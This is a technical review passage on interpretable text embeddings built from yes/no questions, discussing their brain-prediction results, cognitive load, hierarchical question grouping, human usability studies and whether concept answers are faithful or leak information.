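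Passing everything through 214 readable numbers lowered one measure of similarity to the original picture by at most 4%. The weights for individual questions also matched regions known to respond to faces, bodies, places and written words. These weights need to be interpreted as carefully as the weights for stories, since a regression that decodes brain activity may use a voxel only to cancel out noise it shares with other voxels.

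### Why a short list does well on this task

Noise partly explains the short list's lead over LLaMA. With four delays, a LLaMA layer of 4,096 numbers needs 16,384 weights per voxel, but five 15-minute stories provide only about 2,250 images to fit them to. Thirty-five questions need 140 weights. Ridge regression can fit the larger model by keeping its weights small, but this also weakens the useful ones. This explanation fits the results of Singh and colleagues, where the lead was 43% with five stories and 12% with all of them.

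The slow fMRI signal also removes many of the details that dense vectors preserve. Ten words take about three seconds to say, neighbouring fragments share most of their words, and the blood response spreads over several seconds more. The remaining signal mostly reflects whether the speaker has been describing a place, quoting someone or counting something, and a few dozen questions can cover much of that. Consistent with this, the questions alone did poorly on ECoG, which is much faster. But the researchers had chosen those questions for fMRI, so ECoG wasn't an entirely fair test.

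The regression also helps. It tolerates vague questions, and because it can only take a weighted sum of its features, it benefits when each one already expresses something complex. Answering "Does the sentence include dialogue or thoughts directed towards another character?" takes some understanding of the sentence, and the language model does that work before the regression starts. A dense vector may contain the same information in a form that a weighted sum can't easily extract.

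It is unclear how much of the advantage comes from asking questions and how much from having only 35 features. The reviewer suggests selecting 35 dimensions of LLaMA's vectors by the same method and comparing them with the 35 questions. If models fitted to a few stories predict equally well with the LLaMA dimensions, the short list's advantage in that setting comes from its length, and the wording of the questions matters only for interpreting the maps.

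## How many questions are needed and whether a person can read the result

Anyone can read through the 35 questions that predict brain responses about as well as a language model. General-purpose embeddings for comparing texts use thousands of questions, and the answer may be yes for both texts on several hundred of them. Each question is easy to understand, but a person who wants to know exactly why the two texts match has to read all of those several hundred.

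Sun and colleagues call the number of shared yeses the cognitive load. They adapted the idea from COGAM, a 2020 method that counts the visual chunks in an explanation. For two 0/1 vectors u and v,

cognitive load = u · v = Σ uᵢvᵢ

This is also the top half of the cosine formula. The averages over the seven STS datasets are:

| Embedding | Cognitive load | STS score |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted QA-Emb | 1,467 | 65.20 |
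| CQG-MBQA | 449 | 77.60 |
| Bag of words | 6 | 56.22 |

The adapted QA-Emb has only 11% more questions than CQG-MBQA but more than three times the load, because so many of its questions apply to almost any text. For an average pair of texts, 14% of its questions get a yes for both, compared with 5% for CQG-MBQA.

Every shared yes adds the same amount to the similarity score, so when two texts share 449 of them, any ten account for only about 2% of the score. A search tool could list the rarest shared yeses first, since a yes that few texts get is better evidence of a real match. But those questions would still account for only a small part of the score.

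The load also leaves out questions answered yes for only one of the two texts, although these lower the similarity. Suppose two texts have 600 yeses each and share 449. Their similarity is 0.75, and a reader would have to read another 302 questions to see why it isn't higher.

Oda and colleagues extend the measure to the other two tests. For retrieval, they count the yeses shared by a query and the top-ranked document. For clustering, they count the questions with a yes for every text in a cluster. The clustering count is hard to interpret. A question that is true of 99% of a cluster of 1,000 texts describes it well, but it will almost certainly get a no for at least one text and so won't be counted. A cluster with no shared yes would have a load of zero, the best possible value, but no explanation.

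### Fewer questions or a higher threshold

One way to lower the load is to use fewer questions. Sun and colleagues tried lists of different lengths and found that CQG-MBQA's STS score levels off at about 3,000 questions, while the load keeps growing. If the load shrinks in proportion to the list, using 3,000 questions would reduce the shared yeses from 449 to about 140 while lowering the STS score only slightly.

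Another way to lower the load is to raise the answer threshold τ, so that fewer answers count as yes. Sun and colleagues found that this lowers both the load and the STS score. Oda and colleagues found that performance on all three tests peaked at a threshold of about 0.3 and then declined gradually, while the load fell sharply as the threshold rose. Their main tables use 0.5, so the same heads can score a little higher at a lower threshold, but the reader then has a longer list of yes answers to read.

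Sun and colleagues suggest a high threshold for quick decisions and a low one for careful analysis. But a low threshold lets in more doubtful "yes" answers, so the analyst has to read more questions, including more with wrong answers.

QIME's best version limits how much a person has to read by giving each text exactly 256 ones, so two texts with a similarity of 0.5 share 128. That is still a long list of questions, and a 1 in this version doesn't necessarily mean the answer is yes.

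### Grouping specific questions under general ones

Oda and colleagues keep the detailed answers but shorten the list that a person reads. Their system can show one general question, such as whether an article concerns insects, in place of several specific ones about flies and other insects. It works in five steps:

1. The k-means algorithm divides 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters and then splits each cluster into five. Two more rounds of splitting give four levels with 40, 200, 1,000 and 4,996 clusters. (Some third-level clusters had fewer than five texts, too few to split.)
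2. At each level, GPT-4o-mini generates ten questions per cluster by contrasting it with other clusters. After scoring and duplicate removal, the four levels have 213, 861, 3,462 and 13,914 questions.
3. The system links each question to a more general one, called its parent. The candidates are the questions from the larger cluster one level up. GPT-4o-mini turns the questions into statements, and a smaller model, mDeBERTa, estimates the probability that the specific statement entails each general one. The candidate with the highest probability becomes the parent.
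4. A head for each question learns to predict the answer, as in CQG-MBQA.
5. The similarity of two texts comes from the answers at one level, say the fourth. To explain it, the system takes the shared yeses and shows their parents, listing each parent once.

The load is then the number of different parents. If 12 shared questions have three parents between them, the load falls from 12 to 3.

A yes to a specific question justifies a yes to a more general one, since a text about flies is about insects, but a no doesn't answer the general question, since a text that isn't about flies may be about bees. The general questions can therefore summarise what two texts have in common, but not how they differ.

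The table gives the scores when each level serves as an embedding by itself, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Level | Questions | STS | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | 66.94 | 26.27 | 6.39 |
| 2 | 861 | 74.28 | 32.61 | 16.71 |
| 3 | 3,462 | 78.77 | 36.93 | 27.29 |
| 4 | 13,914 | 79.27 | 38.04 | 31.62 |

The 213 top-level questions do better on STS than the adapted QA-Emb's 10,654, but worse on clustering and far worse on retrieval. Going from the third level to the fourth quadruples the number of questions but adds only half a point on STS. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that about 3,000 questions are enough for STS.

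Oda and colleagues consider the third level the best balance between performance and load. It works well for comparing sentences, but using it for search would lower the retrieval score by 4.3 points. Even for retrieval, the gains from adding questions shrink. The rebuilt CQG-MBQA has 16,419 questions and scores 30.93, slightly less than the fourth level.

### Are the general questions good summaries?

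Showing parent questions can't lower any of these scores, because it changes only what the reader sees. For the same reason, the lower load is weak evidence that the explanations are better. The load falls whenever two shared questions have the same parent, even if that parent is uninformative. If the parent of every question were "Does the text contain information?", the load would be 1, but the reader would learn nothing from the explanation.

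Oda and colleagues therefore checked how often a specific question entails its general one, counting a pair as entailment when the probability was above 50%. For many pairs of levels, over 67% of the question pairs met this threshold. General questions rarely entailed specific ones, as one would expect in a hierarchy. The questions also became more concrete at deeper levels, as measured with a dictionary that rates how concrete words are.

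Even so, up to about a third of the links fail for those pairs of levels, and the model that judged the links had also chosen them. One likely reason for the failures is that a third-level cluster has only three or four questions on average, and the system makes one of them the parent even if none fits. A very vague parent, however, passes the check easily, because almost any statement entails that the text contains information.

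Two changes would help. The system could require a minimum probability and show a specific question unchanged if no candidate reaches it. It could also run the general question's head on both texts and show that question only if both answers are yes. This check would take little extra compute, since every level already has its heads.

General questions are also useful when an embedding can have only a few dimensions. To compare the levels fairly, Oda and colleagues randomly sampled as many questions from the deeper levels as there were in the upper levels, using five random seeds. The STS scores hardly differed at a threshold of 0.3, but at 0.7 the general questions did better, especially when there were few of them.

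This is because a specific question seldom gets a yes when the threshold is high. Suppose each one gets a yes for 0.5% of texts, independently of the others. With 213 such questions, a text has about one yes on average, and a third of all texts have none, so their vectors contain nothing to compare. If general questions each get a yes for 10% of texts, 213 of them give a text about 21 yeses on average. A lower threshold narrows this difference by counting less certain answers as yes. The experiment used randomly chosen specific questions, so a carefully chosen set might do better.

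### A published example

Oda and colleagues illustrate the method with the search query "what level is blood pressure too low" and a paragraph that answers it. The paragraph explains that a reading of 90/60 is normal for many people and that doctors treat low blood pressure only if it causes symptoms such as dizziness. The system replaces four shared questions with two general ones:

| Specific questions with a yes for both texts | General question shown to the reader |
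|---|---|
| Is the article likely to be used in academic settings or coursework? Is there a clear intent to explain a concept or process? | Is the article concerned with enhancing understanding or skills? |
| Is the information presented in a clinical or educational context? Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions? | Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts? |

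The load falls from four to two, but the explanation gets worse. From "Related to health or medical conditions", a reader at least learns that both texts are medical, while "Physical or anatomical concepts" would also fit a guide to stretching or a physics lesson. A yes to the specific questions doesn't imply a yes to this general one either, since a text about health insurance is related to health but needn't mention the body. The other general question fits nearly all informative writing. A reader who saw only the two general questions couldn't tell that both texts are about low blood pressure.

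The questions whose answers differ between the query and the paragraph are more informative. They include the one about accepted blood pressure thresholds and one about the absence of "alarming or unsafe conditions". The answer to the second is yes for the query and no for the paragraph, which warns about fainting and falls. But the method has no way to summarise such differences.

This is only one pair, and a search tool could use the general questions as headings that people open to see the specific questions behind them. In this example, though, none of the specific questions shared by the two texts mentions blood pressure either.

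### Can people use long lists?

The load counts every question as one unit, but some lists are easier to read than others. Ten rewordings of "Is the text about health?" add ten to the load but express only one idea. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), people used different kinds of explanations and rated their difficulty from 1 to 5. They tended to rate explanations as harder when they were longer or had more new concepts to keep in mind, and the estimated effect of one more concept was several times that of one more line. None of these changes significantly affected how accurately people did the task. A lower load may therefore make an explanation more pleasant to use without helping people understand it better.

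*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how many concepts people can handle. In the study, 125 online participants looked at photographs with a list of concepts, such as "bed" or "lamp". They marked the concepts they saw and then guessed which of four scene types a model had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
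|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People took more time with longer lists of concepts but didn't guess any better, and even the shortest list helped barely more than example images did. When people could choose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32.

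CQG-MBQA's average load is 449 questions, 14 times that limit. Participants shown 32 concepts spent about 1.4 seconds on each. At that pace, reading 449 questions would take 11 minutes, and reading the adapted QA-Emb's 1,467 would take 35. The limit may not apply exactly, because readers of a question embedding are given the answers and don't have to find them in a picture. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and a specialist checking an important match might accept a longer list.

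Long explanations can also do harm. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people saw a model's predictions, with or without its inner workings. People could more easily predict the output of a transparent model with few features. But they were no better at following the model when it was right, and transparency made them worse at noticing large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. A doctor shown hundreds of correct but irrelevant yes answers could similarly overlook a bad match.

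Results for text are mixed. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and see how a classifier's predictions and explanations changed. Afterwards they predicted its output on new texts only slightly better than chance. The explanations didn't help, even for a simple model that adds up a weight for each word. That model is similar to a question embedding, whose score is also a sum of small readable parts.

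*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports better results for a method designed to produce concepts people understand. Using its explanations, participants correctly predicted a classifier's output 98.3% of the time for beer reviews and 86.7% for news articles, compared with 83.3% and 78.3% for an older concept method. All four figures are multiples of 1/60, so each may be based on as few as 60 answers. Still, the study suggests that the choice of concepts affects how useful an explanation is.

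None of the papers on the four main question-embedding systems reports a test in which people use the answers for a task. Oda and colleagues say their questions need a more comprehensive human evaluation, and Tang and colleagues leave tests in real clinical work to future research.

In a simple experiment, people would see one text and the questions it shares with a hidden second text, then try to pick the second text from five candidates on related subjects. Some participants would see the specific questions, some the general ones, and others only the words the two texts have in common. Vague general questions would do badly in this test, even if their load were low.

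### Do the answers mean what the questions ask?

An explanation is faithful if it gives the real reasons for a result. Question embeddings are fully faithful in one respect, because the similarity depends only on the answers and a reader could recompute it from them. It is less certain that the answers reflect the questions. About a quarter of the yes answers from CQG-MBQA's heads disagree with GPT-4o-mini's answers. If that rate holds for both texts in a pair, GPT-4o-mini would answer yes for both texts on between 250 and 330 of the 449 shared questions, depending on how often the errors fall on the same questions in both texts.

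A correct answer can also have the wrong basis. Researchers who study concept bottleneck models call one form of this problem leakage, where a concept's value carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that increases its score for the label "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Accurate concepts can leak too, so checking their accuracy won't reveal the problem.

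*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two kinds of leakage. Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's version of it, Cⱼ another concept and Y the label to predict. I(A; B) is the mutual information of A and B, which measures how much you learn about one from knowing the other.

- Leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)
- Leakage about the task: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

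For example, a head for "Does the text mention a dose?" leaks if its answers reveal more about whether the text is about cancer than the correct answers would. This could easily happen, because the head's only input is a dense vector, and a text's subject is probably easier to detect in that vector than a single detail. Ramaswamy and colleagues found something similar in images. They studied a scene model whose "bathroom" predictions were supposedly explained by the presence of a toilet, shower or bathtub. The model recognised bathrooms more reliably than simple, separately trained classifiers recognised those objects.

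Question embeddings have some protection against leakage. Their heads are trained on answers to the questions, not on the labels of a later task, so training does not reward them for encoding extra information about those labels. Storing each answer as 0 or 1 also leaves less room for extra information than storing a probability.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels contain no information about the images, and then retraining the model. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in its tests, while one that uses continuous concept values leaked strongly. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), binary concepts also leak, but less.

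With thousands of answers, however, even small leaks can add up. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied image models which, like CQG-MBQA, apply small concept detectors to the output of an unchanged encoder. When they replaced the detectors with random ones that detect no particular concept, the models still classified images with competitive accuracy. They also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a classifier can recover the encoder's original vector from enough random outputs.

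The same trick works for text similarity. Choose 10,000 random directions and record a 1 whenever a text's dense vector points to the positive side of a direction. For two texts whose dense vectors are at an angle θ, the cosine similarity of these 0/1 vectors is about

1 − θ/180°

A dense similarity of 0.6, which is an angle of 53°, becomes about 0.70. A smaller angle gives a higher score, so the ranking of text pairs hardly changes. With AnglE as the encoder, this meaningless embedding would probably come close to AnglE's STS score and beat CQG-MBQA's. A good STS score therefore doesn't show that the answers have anything to do with the questions. None of the three systems with heads has a published comparison with random directions.

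Schmalwasser and colleagues identify systematic error in the training labels as one of two causes of unfaithful detectors. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but a detector learns consistent ones, such as labelling every picture of the sky as containing clouds. The language models that Benara and colleagues tested made this kind of mistake when they classified other quantitative texts as math research.

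The other cause is that people use the detector on data that differs from its training data. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained detectors for the same 32 concepts on two collections of photographs. The detectors were fairly accurate on their own collections, with an average AUROC above 0.85. But the two directions learned for the same concept were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.078. A head trained on web texts may likewise rely on cues that don't work for hospital notes. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a simple classifier to tell the old data from the new. If it succeeds easily, the detector will probably make more errors on the new data.

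Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless or even necessary. A list of concepts is nearly always incomplete, and a model limited to an incomplete list loses accuracy. Even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if important concepts are missing. On this view, the important test is whether predictions improve when an expert corrects the concepts.

This is a reasonable defence of a classifier, and leakage might even help a question embedding in retrieval, where the questions miss so many names and details. It is less convincing when the answers serve as the explanation, because a reader who sees a yes cannot tell that it stands for something else. Correcting answers also has little effect when there are so many. If two texts have 600 yeses each and share 449, changing one wrong shared yes to a no lowers their similarity only from 0.748 to 0.747, so a doctor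 could correct the most important answer and see no change in the search results.

Editing the texts would test the heads more directly. If "The new drug lowered blood pressure" becomes "The new drug raised blood pressure", the answer to "Does the text report an improvement?" should change, and the answer to "Is the text about health?" should stay the same. A few hundred such edits, each listed with the answers that should change, would show how often the heads respond to the property their questions are about.
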